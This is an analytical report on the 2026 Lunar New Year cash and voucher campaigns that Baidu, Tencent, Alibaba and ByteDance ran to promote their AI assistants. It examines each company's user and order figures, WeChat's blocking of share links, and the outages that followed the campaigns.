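From 26 January to 12 March, people could collect red packets in the Baidu app, which is mainly a search engine, or the Ernie app. Yang describes an interactive story called "Fantastic Life" (奇幻人生), in which users earned packets by trying nearly 200 AI effects. Baidu also rewarded people for searching with a photo and making videos with AI, according to Li's *30亿请客 vs 社交派对* (2026).

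The biggest prizes were in a card-collecting game with four rounds. One of the rare cards was 马上发财 ("get rich right away"), a pun for the Year of the Horse because 马上 literally means "on horseback". The first 1,000 people to complete the rare cards could win 10,000 yuan. This was the most anyone could receive, according to China Economic Review's *China's tech giants to hand out millions for Lunar New Year*.

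If 1,000 people won the full 10,000 yuan, the top prizes cost 10 million yuan, or 2% of the budget. With 1,000 winners in each of the four rounds, they would have cost 40 million. The rest was available for smaller packets over the 46 days. Spread evenly over that period, the 500 million yuan budget comes to about 11 million a day, at most a quarter of Tencent's daily rate. Divided among the 202 million people who used the assistant in December, it comes to about 2.50 yuan each.

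Baidu had spent more, and much faster, in 2019, when it gave away 1 billion yuan over the Lunar New Year holiday, most of it during the Spring Festival Gala, which it sponsored. The hosts repeatedly urged viewers to open the Baidu app, and Baidu counted around 300 million active users during the show, according to Caixin Global's *China's Internet Giants Hand Out Billions of Yuan in Digital Red Envelopes* (2019). To withdraw their winnings, people had to give personal information and link a bank card to Baidu's financial arm.

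In 2026 Baidu had half the money and a partnership with Beijing Satellite TV's smaller gala. Most of the country would not hear about its offer on a single evening. Instead, the long campaign and repeated card rounds gave people reasons to come back, which suited Baidu because it wanted them to get used to a new button in an old app.

### An assistant inside a search app

Cheng reported that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, named search agents as the company's main focus at his first staff address of 2026. Baidu was testing two ways of adding AI to search. One, called Baikan, puts a large picture and an AI-written answer in the search results. The other, a button in the middle of the bottom row of the Baidu app, opens Ernie as a chatbot. Neither requires the user to download or register for anything.

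Some of the assistant's uses were seasonal. Gu (2026), in *百度卡位AI入口 文心助手率先跑出四倍增速*, describes someone who searches for New Year's Eve dinner recipes and gets detailed instructions from the assistant. The assistant could also phone an older relative to pass on New Year greetings. Gu's article is promotional in tone, but the examples show that Baidu meant people to come across the assistant while looking for something else.

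Tencent had to persuade people to install Yuanbao, whereas Baidu could send its search users to Ernie at almost no extra cost. Cheng noted that, according to Google, the same approach had greatly increased Gemini's audience on Android.

But someone who taps a button during a search has not necessarily chosen an AI assistant. They may not remember the assistant's name, and may open Doubao the next time they have a question for an AI. Baidu's assistant also depends on the search app for its audience, so it will reach fewer new people if the app loses users.

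### 202 million users or 826,000?

In January the Wall Street Journal reported that Ernie had passed 200 million monthly users, according to Cheng. Baidu later put the December figure at 202 million. Yet Morgan Stanley, using QuestMobile's data, found that the separate Ernie app never had more than 826,000 daily users during the contest. Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), which summarizes the bank's report, called Baidu "almost absent" from the battle.

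| What was counted | Users | When | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu app, monthly | 679 million | December 2025 | Baidu |
| Ernie Assistant, monthly | 202 million | December 2025 | Baidu |
| Separate Ernie app, weekly peak | 3.4 million | 9–15 February 2026 | QuestMobile |
| Separate Ernie app, daily peak | 826,000 | February 2026 | QuestMobile |

The difference between monthly and daily counts explains only a little of the gap. If the Ernie app had repeated its best week four times, with entirely new users each week, it would have reached only 13.6 million people in four weeks, less than 7% of 202 million.

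The two counts differ mainly in where people used the assistant. Someone who looks up a train time in the Baidu app and taps the Ernie button once counts as a monthly user of Ernie Assistant. The count for the separate app includes only people who opened that app. QuestMobile also reports stand-alone AI apps and AI plugins as separate categories, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026).

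Both numbers can therefore be right, but neither measures the effect of the giveaway. The 202 million figure covers people who were already using the assistant in December, a month before Baidu began paying out money. The 826,000 figure excludes the search app, where Baidu was also giving away money and had by far its largest audience.

The evidence is fairly clear that the separate app's surge in users was brief. It had 3.4 million weekly users in the week before the Gala, 55% above its average of 2.2 million for the year so far. The following week that fell by 27%, to about 2.5 million, although Baidu's offer still had more than two weeks to run. Daily users rose to 32% above their average of 627,000, then fell by 18%. These averages may include the first weeks of the campaign, so the gain over an ordinary week in early January could have been somewhat larger. Nikkei Asia found a similar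 pattern in downloads, with a short boom followed by a quick fall in Ernie's ranking.

An unknown and probably large part of the budget went to people in the search app, so dividing all of it by the 1.2 million extra weekly users overstates what Baidu paid for each of them. The result is more than 400 yuan per user, which would be a terrible price because most of them left within days.

Morgan Stanley also looked at the search app and found that its daily and weekly use had fallen week by week since the start of the year. This is weak evidence about use of the assistant, because the count includes everyone who opened the app for any reason. Baidu (2026) reported 655 million monthly users of the app in March, 24 million fewer than in December. If the share of app users who used the assistant had risen from 30% to 35% over those months, for example, the assistant would have gained about 26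 million users while the app lost 24 million. Baidu has not published the actual share for March. "Almost absent" is therefore a fair description of the separate app, but Morgan Stanley's figures don't show that it applies to the assistant as a whole.

### Why was Baidu missing from the Reuters comparison?

Pan and Goh didn't explain why Baidu was absent from the AICPB survey they used. A plausible reason is that the survey compared stand-alone apps and the Ernie app was too small to matter. The Qwen app had the lowest peak of the three in AICPB's data, at 30 million daily users, but that was about 36 times the Ernie app's peak in QuestMobile's data.

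Cheng, writing in the same season, also named three main contenders, but listed Doubao, Ernie and Qwen, leaving out Yuanbao. Cheng used the companies' own totals, and Baidu looked very strong on monthly users, with 202 million in December, more than the 163 million that Yang and others gave for Doubao.

That comparison favors Baidu because its assistant is built into a large search app, while people mostly had to install the other assistant. A fairer comparison would also count people who used Doubao inside Douyin or Yuanbao inside WeChat, which would raise both companies' totals. No published ranking of the holiday contest counted all four assistants this way. Adding the Ernie app to the Reuters comparison would have put Baidu a distant fourth and left Doubao in first place.

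### Baidu's own account

On 10 February, two weeks into the campaign, Baidu announced that Ernie Assistant's monthly users had grown fourfold in a year. (The Chinese wording, 增长4倍, can also mean fivefold.) Over the same period, use of its image generator had grown 50-fold, its video generator 40-fold, and its AI phone calls almost fourfold. Gu took this as a sign that people were moving from holiday curiosity to regular use.

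The announcement gave no starting numbers, so nobody outside the company can check the multiples. Even if they are correct, they include a year of growth that had nothing to do with red packets, because they compare February 2026 with February 2025. If the assistant had 50 million monthly users in February 2025, for example, that number had already quadrupled by December.

The growth in images and videos is weaker evidence still, because Baidu counted uses rather than users and was paying people to try AI effects and make videos. One person trying 30 effects for a red packet could add 30 uses in an evening and never return. A 50-fold increase from a low base is therefore plausible, but it does not show that anyone had formed a habit.

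Robin Li gave better evidence on Baidu's results call of 18 May, according to MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He said that in the year to March the assistant's daily users had nearly doubled, daily conversation rounds had more than tripled, and more users were coming back the next day. If the rounds are counted across all users, the average daily user was exchanging at least 50% more messages than a year earlier. Most of March came after the campaign, which ended on the 12th, so the cash can only partly have inflated these numbers.

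Li's figures are harder to reconcile with the February announcement. Monthly users had at least quadrupled by February, but daily users had not quite doubled by March. If the monthly multiple still held in March, the average user was opening the assistant on fewer than half as many days as a year before. Alternatively, many of February's users may have left, or the assistant may already have grown a good deal between February and March 2025, which would make the later increase look smaller. Baidu could settle this by publishing its daily and monthly users for each month, but its first-quarter release omitted the assistant's monthly total, which Baidu had reported for December.

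That earlier total of 202 million is at least specific, and it is plausible for a button in an app with 679 million users. But Baidu states in a footnote that it comes from internal records that no auditor has examined.

The accounts also don't show whether Baidu paid out the whole 500 million yuan. The campaign fell entirely within the first quarter, when Baidu's selling, general and administrative expenses dropped to 4.9 billion yuan from 7.4 billion in the previous quarter. Baidu attributed the drop to lower expected credit losses and staff costs. The full giveaway would have equalled about a tenth of the quarter's total, so these larger changes could have hidden it.

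The size of the search app's audience is the only result that outsiders can follow in both Baidu's reports and QuestMobile's data, and both show a decline. Li Wenyao, the Huanqiu reporter who described the photo and video tasks, thought the campaign was meant partly to keep the app's users from leaving. The app might have lost more users without the campaign, but it kept losing them after the cash ran out. In June, Baidu (2026) counted 644 million monthly users, 35 million fewer than in December.

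## How did Tencent's one-billion-yuan giveaway work?

Tencent paid people to try Yuanbao's features and to bring their friends to the app. So many friends joined and filled group chats with links that WeChat, which Tencent also owns, blocked the links on the fourth day.

### From the first draw to the withdrawal

Users needed version 2.55.0 or later of the Yuanbao app to take part from midnight on 1 February, according to Sina's *微信封禁自家“兄弟”红包，打的什么牌？* (2026). People who had signed up in the app beforehand received extra draws. Deep News' *Tencent Wrongly Accused! Users Mistake Yuanbao for Insurance Platform, Demand Refunds* describes two main kinds of red packet. The main draw gave users a chance at a random sum of cash. To open a "blessing" packet, users had to give Yuanbao a suitable phrase or answer, such as an expression containing the word "horse", a line of poetry or the solution to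 a physics problem. Some packets opened when users sang or shouted "giddy-up" at the phone.

Everyone could claim a basic packet without doing anything. People could then earn more draws in two main ways. They could complete tasks such as making a picture with AI, for which Tencent supplied more than 400 New Year templates. They could also share a link in a chat and get one more draw for each friend who claimed a packet through it, up to 30. Those friends could then join the draw and share links too.

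The top prize was a "little horse card" worth 10,000 yuan. The first one turned up 44 seconds after the campaign began, according to Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Data on 1 Billion Yuan Cash Red Packet Campaign*, a summary of Tencent's report. On New Year's Eve Tencent released 100 new cards, and users claimed them all within eight hours. Those 100 cards cost 1 million yuan, or 0.1% of the budget. Most draws were worth very little. Even if Tencent had put the whole billion into the main draw, the 3.6 billion draws it counted would have paid an average of 0.28 yuan each, about four US cents.

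Users could not withdraw their winnings to WeChat until 4 February, so the earliest participants had to open Yuanbao again to get their money. New packets appeared every day at midnight, and people claimed them fastest then because many stayed up for them. The app failed for a time on 2 February, which Tencent blamed on a surge in traffic.

### Yuanbao Pai

The giveaway also introduced Yuanbao Pai, a group-chat feature that English-language reports often call "Yuanbao Party". Pony Ma told staff it had been a top-secret project. Users create or join a group, called a *pai*, with the assistant as a member. Anyone in the group can type @Yuanbao to ask it, for example, to summarize a long conversation or turn a photo into a sticker. It can also run a daily check-in for a group that wants to exercise or read more, and remind people who fall behind.

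Ma said the groups were also for watching films and listening to music together, according to *Tencent unveils AI-powered social feature amid intense competition* (Cheng, 2026). From 14 to 16 February, members could watch the NBA All-Star games in a *pai* and ask the assistant questions during play, according to DoNews' news page *元宝* (2026). They could invite friends from WeChat and QQ, Tencent's older messaging service, with a link or a group number.

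Tencent wanted Yuanbao Pai to give the assistant the network effect it lacked, but seems to have hurried the launch. It began testing the feature with a small number of invited users on 26 January, and Li (2026), in *Tencent tests AI social networking*, expected a public release after the holiday. But by 2 February people who came for red packets were already finding it in the app. Ma Jinnan (2026), in *Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent’s Great AI Expectations*, described them as confused by what looked like a WeChat group, with little guidance on what to do there or how it differed from the groups they already had.

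Ma Jinnan also doubted that better guidance would make the idea work. A person can switch to a cheaper delivery app alone, but moving a family chat means persuading the whole family. The assistant also adds little to much of what groups do. Friends who are gossiping don't want a precise answer, and people in a work group with too many messages may not want more from an AI. Summaries and reminders could still be useful, but Tencent could offer them in WeChat, where the groups already are. In May it did something similar when WeChat began letting users forward a group's messages to Yuanbao for a summary.

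Tencent paid people to try the feature by handing out surprise packets in the groups more than 11 million times during the campaign. It did not report how many groups were still active when the packets stopped.

### Why did WeChat block Yuanbao?

On the first morning of the campaign, many people woke to find their family, work, alumni and neighbourhood groups on WeChat full of Yuanbao links. Some groups removed members who kept posting them, and Ma Jinnan reported a joke that WeChat's founder, Zhang Xiaolong, would soon shut the campaign down. Keen participants set up "mutual-aid groups" whose members claimed one another's packets, which earned them all draws without bothering people outside the group.

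WeChat has long forbidden what it calls "induced sharing", in which an outside page rewards people for passing on its link. By 2 February people were asking why Yuanbao was allowed to do this. According to an internal Tencent letter, which the news site The Paper reported that day, the campaign was fundamentally different from the marketing that WeChat opposed because users could receive the basic packet with "no threshold", without having to recruit anyone or collect cards first.

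The letter was right about the basic packet, but people were filling the groups with links to earn extra draws, which did depend on getting friends to claim.

At 10:26 a.m. on 4 February, WeChat announced that it had restricted Yuanbao's links. It said users had complained that the campaign used tasks and red packets to get people to post links in groups repeatedly. Anyone who tapped a link saw a warning about induced sharing and had to copy the address into a browser to continue. Huang (2026), in *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"*, says WeChat applied its specifications for managing the content of external links. Juejin's *WeChat responds to blocking Yuanbao* (2026), a post on a site for software developers, identifies the clause as 2.1.2, on inducing people to share by offering them benefits.

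Zhou Yi, WeChat's public relations director, wrote that "user experience comes first, we treat everyone equally", and added a meme captioned "When I go crazy, I'll even hit myself." Within about 15 minutes of WeChat's announcement, Yuanbao's team said it was urgently changing how sharing worked. It switched to passphrases, lines of text that a friend copies from the chat and takes to Yuanbao. Using a passphrase took more effort than tapping a link, but WeChat had no link to block.

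WeChat has its own division within Tencent, while Yuanbao belongs to the cloud-computing division, so their interests partly differed. Yuanbao needed new users quickly, while WeChat already had nearly everyone and could only lose by letting its groups fill with advertising. Huang thought that exempting Yuanbao from the rule would have destroyed WeChat's credibility when it enforced the rule against others.

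WeChat had applied such rules to Tencent's own services before. Ahead of the 2018 holiday, it barred several platforms from using red packets to get people to share their promotions on Moments, WeChat's social feed. *WeChat Bans Share-to-Moments by Other Platforms Over Spring Festival* (Dou, 2018) lists the news app Toutiao, the retailer JD.com and Tencent's own sports site among the barred platforms.

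Tencent also had a legal reason for caution. In 2021 China's technology regulator told internet companies to stop blocking links to their rivals, and WeChat began to allow outside links that September, as The Star's *Tencent opens WeChat to rivals’ links as China app walls crumble* (2021) reported. The Juejin post argued that WeChat would risk an antitrust investigation if it punished a competitor for induced sharing but let Yuanbao do the same. The post gives no evidence that anyone at Tencent considered this, but the risk was real because Yuanbao's rivals were about to hand out money too.

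WeChat blocked links to Baidu's red packets on the same day as Yuanbao's. After Alibaba's campaign began on 6 February, WeChat blocked the Qwen app's share links and then stopped people from copying the app's share codes out of chats, according to Particle.news' *Qianwen Extends Festival Giveaway to Feb. 28, Expands to Hema and Tmall*. Tencent said it was enforcing its rules equally. That was true of links, and because WeChat had blocked Yuanbao's before Qwen's, it was hard for Alibaba to complain of discrimination. To treat codes equally, WeChat would also have to stop people from copying Yuanbao's new passphrases.

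The timing still favored Yuanbao, because its links had circulated freely for three days before the block. That was long enough for it to reach the top of Apple's free chart, where it stayed through 4 February. Huang called the block a heavy blow to the campaign, but Yuanbao's weekly users kept rising through the week after New Year's Eve, according to QuestMobile data reported by Wallstreetcn.

### What do Tencent's results measure?

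Tencent published most of its results on 17 February, covering the 16 days up to the end of New Year's Eve.

| What Tencent counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Draws on the main campaign page | More than 3.6 billion |
| AI tasks completed in the app's "Create" section | More than 1 billion |
| Claims of packets that other users had shared | More than 210 million |
| People who received such a packet | More than 34 million |
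| "Blessing" packets opened | More than 64 million |
| Active participants from third-tier and smaller cities | 49% |
| Daily users at the peak | More than 50 million |
| Monthly users | 114 million |

Users made 3.6 billion draws, or about 225 million a day. That is at least four per user, even on a day with 50 million users. The total is the largest of the figures but the least informative about AI, because people would also have come back for repeated chances at cash in an app without AI.

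The billion AI tasks are closer to what Tencent wanted, because each one involved using the assistant's technology. But users could earn another draw by completing a task, and templates left them little to do. Two of the most popular templates were called "Money Full Bag" and "This User is Getting Rich". Many people probably learned that Yuanbao could make pictures, but the count doesn't show how many later made one without a reward.

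The 34 million people who claimed shared packets took 210 million in total, or about six each, which fits the stories of mutual-aid groups. That is equal to only 30% of Yuanbao's 114 million monthly users, and some recipients must have had the app already. Most of the monthly users therefore either had used Yuanbao before or arrived in some other way, such as through advertising or news of the giveaway.

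Chinese marketers sort cities into tiers by size and wealth. Tencent's 49% figure shows that the offer reached many people in the smaller cities the companies were targeting. Tencent gave no share from before February, so the figure doesn't show whether the campaign changed who used Yuanbao. The share was 47% among people who took part in Yuanbao Pai, so the new feature and the cash drew similar proportions of people from smaller cities.

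The daily and monthly totals count someone who asked for help with a contract the same as someone who tapped for a few cents. The monthly total was about three and a half times the nearly 33 million that Caixin reported for September 2025, though the two counts may use different methods. The daily figure is a peak, and QuestMobile put that peak about 10 million lower. By either count, Tencent got a very large number of people to open Yuanbao.

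On 6 February Tencent reported that new users were exchanging more than eight rounds of questions and answers a day with Yuanbao and that the average user was spending over 80% more time in the app, according to Deep News' *Tencent Unveils New Spring Festival Red Envelope Feature in Yuanbao App*. Eight rounds are more than someone needs to collect a packet and leave, although riddles for "blessing" packets may account for some of them. The claim about time is more doubtful, because QuestMobile found that average daily time per user fell by about a third from its January level and was already lower in the first full week of the campaign. Tencent did not explain how it measured time, so the conflict between the two findings remains unresolved.

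### Cash without a reason to stay

Critics doubted the campaign before these results came in. On its second day, Ma Jinnan predicted that it would attract passers-by who would "grab the red envelopes and leave", because Tencent had promoted the money rather than anything the assistant did well. Someone who had just won two yuan in Yuanbao had no obvious next step, unlike the winners of WeChat's early red packets. Sun argued that the promotion could even do harm. If the assistant was weaker than its rivals, bringing in more people would only let more of them find that out, and Tencent should have spent the money on a better model.

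Sun probably overstated how many newcomers would compare models, since people who had never used an assistant had nothing to compare Yuanbao with. But they could still have a bad first experience. On New Year's Eve, a user in Xi'an was revising a greeting picture with Yuanbao when it responded with abuse. Tencent called it a model malfunction, fixed it and apologized.

Huang made a milder version of the argument, saying that Yuanbao was no better than its competitors at conversation or making pictures, so people had little reason to make it their first choice once the cash ran out. John Choi, an analyst at the bank Daiwa quoted by Nikkei Asia, also told investors to watch retention rather than downloads, but he thought a company's other services mattered as much as its model in keeping users. That view was more encouraging for Tencent, which could connect Yuanbao to WeChat.

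Tencent's answer was partly in the product, with tasks that showed people what Yuanbao could do and groups meant to give them company there after the holiday. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said on 3 February that Tencent was strongest in consumer products and was looking for ways to make today's models more useful to people. Sources close to the company said it had debated the campaign many times and wanted to judge it by its long-term results. In November 2026, Martin Lau said that Yuanbao had not achieved the success Tencent first expected and that the company had cut spending on it substantially, according to TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026).

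## How did Alibaba's three-billion-yuan voucher campaign work?

Alibaba gave people 25 yuan towards an order placed through the Qwen app, hoping they would get used to shopping by asking an assistant. Alibaba reported that users placed 120 million orders in the first six days. Demand on the first day was so high that the app stopped working for some users.

### Why did Alibaba pay for purchases?

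Unlike Tencent's cash, the voucher had no value until its owner ordered something. A member of the Qwen team told the news service Yicai that most assistants still only chatted with users, and that Qwen's goal was a place in people's "everyday spending and consumption activities" (Chen, *Alibaba to Spend USD420 Million Over Chinese New Year*). Caixin's *Alibaba Pledges $432 Million in Lunar New Year AI Subsidy War* (2026) also said the aim was to make shopping with AI a habit.

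Alibaba's earlier general chatbot, Tongyi, had done badly, with far fewer monthly users than Doubao, and the company rebuilt it as the Qwen app. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba Turns Qwen From Chatbot to AI Task Performer Across Its Ecosystem*, cited analysts who thought that Alibaba still lacked a "super entry point" for consumers. Paying people to log in would have made Qwen compete as a chatbot, where Doubao was well ahead. Vouchers for orders suited Alibaba better because it owned the delivery service and its affiliate Ant Group ran Alipay.

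A first purchase also completed some of the setup for later ones, because users had to link a Taobao account before they could order, much as WeChat's users had to link a bank card in 2014. The Taobao link probably bound users to the assistant less strongly, since many already had an account and could keep using it without the assistant. But the voucher money went to shops that sell through Alibaba, so the company gained delivery orders even from people who never opened the Qwen app again.

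Milk tea was a sensible first product. Alibaba said in January that it was starting with services people already used habitually. Many teas were cheap enough that 25 yuan covered most or all of the price, and a mistake in a tea order matters much less than one in a flight booking.

The campaign consisted mainly of vouchers but also included some cash. Alibaba Cloud (2026) described the 3 billion yuan as the total value of incentives and digital red packets. Viewers of the four regional galas Alibaba sponsored could receive cash through the app, according to Yicai's *Jack Ma Visits Qwen Team*.

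### One order, step by step

When Chen and Zhang asked the Qwen app for a coffee in January, it proposed an Americano from the Luckin chain and a delivery address based on their location. They tapped "Choose it" and went on to Alipay to pay. An order for milk tea during the campaign worked in much the same way, with the voucher added:

| Step | What the user does | What does the rest |
|---|---|---|
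| Request | Says or types what they want | The AI model interprets the request |
| Choice | Picks a drink and gives preferences such as sweetness | The model presents suggestions from shops on Taobao Instant Commerce |
| Discount | Nothing | The app applies the voucher automatically |
| Payment | Confirms it | Alipay takes whatever the voucher doesn't cover |
| Delivery | Waits | Taobao Instant Commerce passes on the order; the shop makes the drink and a rider brings it |

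The voucher took 25 yuan off the price of a tea and had no minimum spend. A 28-yuan tea cost the user 3 yuan, and a tea priced at 25 yuan or less was free.

The model turns a loose request into a specific order through conversation, and Alibaba's shopping and payment services handle the rest, as they had for years. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) likewise described the whole system as mainly AI placed in front of existing infrastructure. For the user, conversation replaces scrolling through shops and menus. The Hangzhou government's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026) put a purchase at two or three turns of conversation, less than half the usual number in a shopping app. That comparison is rough because people tap through a shopping app instead of conversing with it.

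The user chooses the drink and approves the payment. Alipay's AI Pay, which handles payment inside the chat, does not let the assistant spend without the user's confirmation. In January Alipay introduced a set of rules for such purchases, the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol, and the Qwen app was the first platform to adopt it, according to Alipay (2026). Caixin said the protocol was meant to make every action by an AI traceable and verifiable. Such a record would help settle who was at fault if the wrong order arrived.

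### The first weekend

On 4 February Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, visited the Qwen team. Two days later, at midnight, the team released a limited batch of 50,000 vouchers. It expected them to last until 6 a.m., but people claimed them all in eight minutes. Orders kept coming at one and two in the morning, and staff worked through the night, according to Wu Jia, who runs Alibaba's consumer AI business, in Deep News' *Qianwen President Wu Jia*. Wu said the team had forecast 1 million orders for the first day and received 15 million.

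Anyone who downloaded or updated the app got a voucher, and people could earn more by inviting friends. Inviting three in one day also entered them in a draw for prizes worth up to 10,000 yuan. WeChat blocked the invitation links, but this did little to slow the rush. Alibaba gave away more than a million milk-tea vouchers in under three hours, and people in several parts of China could not open the campaign page. *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* (Chen, 2026) reported that day that an Alibaba official said the company was "urgently adding resources".

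The app took 5 million orders in the first five hours and 10 million in the first nine, according to Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). That averages about 300 orders a second over the nine hours.

More than 300,000 drinks shops accepted the voucher, including branches of Heytea, Nayuki and Luckin. In Zhengzhou, delivery drivers queued outside a milk-tea shop to collect orders. Michigan Public mentioned videos and reports of chaos in takeaway shops elsewhere. A shop with three workers could not make tea ten times as fast, though Alibaba could add computing power within hours.

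The app was still struggling two days later. On Sunday 8 February, a post on Qwen's official account on Weibo, a Chinese social network, said that it was overloaded and begged users to give it a break. By Monday the app had temporarily stopped issuing vouchers. When Reuters journalists tried to buy something, it repeatedly rejected the request on the grounds that too many people were taking part. A notice in the app told shoppers that their vouchers were valid until 28 February, according to *Qwen hits capacity* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Malay Mail. Alibaba declined to comment on the technical problems.

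Wu later called the campaign a large-scale "AI stress test" for society. He said people's requests to an assistant vary more than their use of ordinary services and need much more computing. This is a plausible reason for the overload, but Alibaba had also planned for only one-fifteenth of the orders it received.

The failures may have given many new users a bad first impression of the app. According to QuestMobile data reported by Wallstreetcn, 58.5 million people used it on 6 February, and 14.8 million of them took part in the campaign. Beforehand, about 17 million people used it on an ordinary day. So at least 26 million more people than usual opened the app without being counted as participants. Some may have been curious or collecting a voucher for later, but others probably wanted to order tea and couldn't get the page to load.

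### More vouchers and later deadlines

The first wave was due to end on 12 February, and Alibaba had planned a second wave of cash red packets of up to 2,888 yuan, starting on the 13th. On the afternoon of the 14th, the day the market regulator published its warning about excessive competition, Alibaba announced more vouchers, again worth 25 yuan each. Each person could claim up to ten by Lunar New Year's Day on 17 February. New users got their first voucher free, and after that both the inviter and the new user got one for each successful invitation.

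The new vouchers covered more purchases, including film tickets, hotels, flights and admission to tourist attractions. Deep News' *Qianwen Extends Free Service by Three Days* gives the example of someone who asks for a ticket to Hanshan Temple for the next day. The app finds tickets through Fliggy, Alibaba's travel agency, warns that Saturday will be crowded and suggests going in the morning. The user then chooses a ticket and pays. The model does a little more here than it does for a tea order, because it offers advice the user did not ask for.

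Alibaba also moved the vouchers' expiry date from 23 February to 28 February and then to 3 March, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of Morgan Stanley's research. But Deep News reported that vouchers issued from 14 February would remain valid until 30 April. The dates may apply to different batches. If the April date is correct, some people could still have been using vouchers two months after the holiday, which would make the app's later user numbers harder to interpret.

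### What did people order, and who were they?

All the order totals come from Alibaba. Wang (2026), writing for the company's news site, reported 120 million orders for 6 to 11 February. By 23 February the total was nearly 200 million. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals and Wu's first-day figure.

| Dates in February | Orders | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 million | 15 million |
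| 7–11 | About 105 million | 21 million |
| 12–23 | About 80 million | 7 million |

Orders rose after the first day, even though the app was turning people away on the 9th. They then fell by about two-thirds. By then many people had used their first voucher, and they had to find friends who did not yet have the app to get several more.

The early totals have some outside support. QuestMobile counted 14.8 million participants on 6 February, close to Wu's 15 million orders, and 19.7 million on the 7th, close to the daily average for that week. AICPB's estimate of the app's daily users is harder to reconcile with those totals. It put the peak at 30 million, so two-thirds of the app's users would have had to place an order on an average day. QuestMobile put the peak at 73.5 million, and Wu said Alibaba's internal number was slightly higher.

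Alipay also announced 120 million AI Pay transactions in a week, the same number as Alibaba's orders. This is only weak evidence for Alibaba's figure, because the two companies are affiliates and AI Pay also works in other apps and on smart glasses.

The orders included 55.2 million cups of milk tea, 35.2 million of fruit tea and 11.4 million of coffee, or about 102 million drinks in all. Because one order can contain several cups, at least roughly half of the 200 million orders contained none of these drinks. People also bought more than 3,000 tonnes of eggs, or some 2 million trays of 30 at about 1.5 kilograms a tray.

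Free tea is a better explanation for the surge than Alibaba's new model, Qwen3.5-Plus, which the Hangzhou government's account credits. Alibaba released the model on 16 February, when people had already placed well over half of the orders.

Nearly half of the orders came from counties and rural areas, where the companies hoped to find people new to AI. Some of these customers may have been city residents visiting their families. That is less likely for orders placed in the first six days, which ended before the holiday began on the 15th, although some people travel early.

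Wang also reported that about 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first online purchase through the Qwen app in those six days. By 23 February, more than 4 million people in that age group had placed an order. This is a small share of the customers but a large number for an age group in which CNNIC had counted only 31 million AI users in December.

The claim about first purchases needs some caution. Alibaba can see whether someone has bought from its own services before, but it can't easily tell whether they have shopped with a competitor. An order from a grandmother's account also doesn't prove that she placed it, since a grandchild could easily have ordered the tea for her. Deep News described online tips for collecting all ten vouchers by signing up relatives at family gatherings. Those tips concerned the second wave, but the first also rewarded invitations.

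### A new habit or cheap tea?

Wu said the campaign was more than an aggressive subsidy. Ordering tea or a film ticket might look trivial, he said, but it was the first time AI had really taken part in consumers' decisions and transactions. He judged success less by daily users than by how often people began a request with "Qwen, help me", which he took as a sign that they were forming a habit.

By 17 February, users had asked the app for help more than 5 billion times, according to Caixin. That seems far more than purchases can explain, since even 200 million orders, at two or three requests each, would account for only 400 to 600 million. People could also ask for help with other things, but some of the remaining requests were probably repeated attempts to place an order while the app was overloaded, which don't show that people were forming a habit of using it.

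The number of orders per person is more informative. Wallstreetcn reported that more than 130 million people had made their first AI-assisted purchase through the app by 17 February. Dividing the nearly 200 million orders placed by the 23rd among them gives an average of about 1.5 each, so nearly half of them, if not more, must have ordered only once. A single order is enough to show someone how the assistant works, but not to change how they shop. Caixin, however, describes the 130 million more loosely, as people who used the shopping features. If many of them bought nothing, the actual customers ordered more often.

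Travel bookings offer somewhat better evidence that the assistant itself was useful. Fliggy's AI orders rose more than eightfold from their pre-holiday level, according to China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026). The average flight cost over 700 yuan, so a 25-yuan voucher paid for less than 4% of it. But airlines, hotels and other travel companies offered further discounts through the app, worth up to 300 yuan on a single purchase. The growth also started from a low base. Caixin reported a 372-fold rise in film bookings, which Alibaba had only just added to the app. Without the number of tickets, it is hard to tell from such multiples how many people wanted to book this way.

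Morgan Stanley concluded that people were mostly opening Alibaba's app to collect vouchers and place orders. The main evidence for this is the time they spent in it. According to QuestMobile, users averaged 6.3 minutes a day before the campaign. The average rose to 7 minutes in the week of 2 to 8 February, then fell to 5 minutes the following week and about 3 minutes in the week of 16 to 22 February, the lowest on record. Doubao's users spent 8.7 minutes a day in their app in that last week.

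A fall in the average time spent in an app is not necessarily bad if the app is meant to save people time. A two-minute visit is a success if the user managed to order lunch. The average can also fall because many newcomers make short visits, even if none of the earlier users have lost interest.

But this defence is weak for the last of those weeks. From 16 to 22 February the app had 127 million weekly users, who placed about 7 million orders a day, or just under 50 million for the week. Well over half of the users therefore ordered nothing, yet people still spent an average of only about three minutes a day in the app.

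About half of the orders were for things other than tea, but "cheap tea" is still a fair description of the incentive because the vouchers also paid for groceries. Alibaba's totals don't separate orders that used a voucher from those that didn't. Morgan Stanley assumed that practically all orders used one when it estimated that the company had actually spent more than 5 billion yuan. Full-price orders from people who had started with a free tea would be much stronger evidence of a habit, but Alibaba has not published how many there were.

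Zhang Shule, an internet analyst Chen interviewed before the launch, doubted that holiday giveaways would shift market share much, because people learn nothing from a gift about how good an app is. Alibaba's voucher partly avoided this problem because people had to try the assistant's main selling point to spend it.

During the holiday, the app's shopping features covered only a few trial categories of Taobao's goods, so users who liked the experience could not yet do much more with it. Alibaba connected the app to the full catalogue of more than 4 billion products on 11 May, according to Alibaba (2026), more than two months after the voucher offer ended.

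## How did ByteDance promote Doubao?

ByteDance built its campaign around the Spring Festival Gala. Hosts asked viewers to make New Year greetings with Doubao, and participants could win cash or one of more than 100,000 gadgets. Doubao's use surged that evening, but the show was only part of the reason. Doubao already had the largest audience of the competing apps, and ByteDance had released a widely praised video model four days earlier.

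### A place in the Gala

Zhang and Xing (2025) reported in *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner for China’s 2026 Spring Festival* that the state broadcaster announced the partnership on 28 December 2025. Volcano Engine, which sells other businesses computing power and access to ByteDance's models, was to help with the programme, the audience's online activities and the live video.

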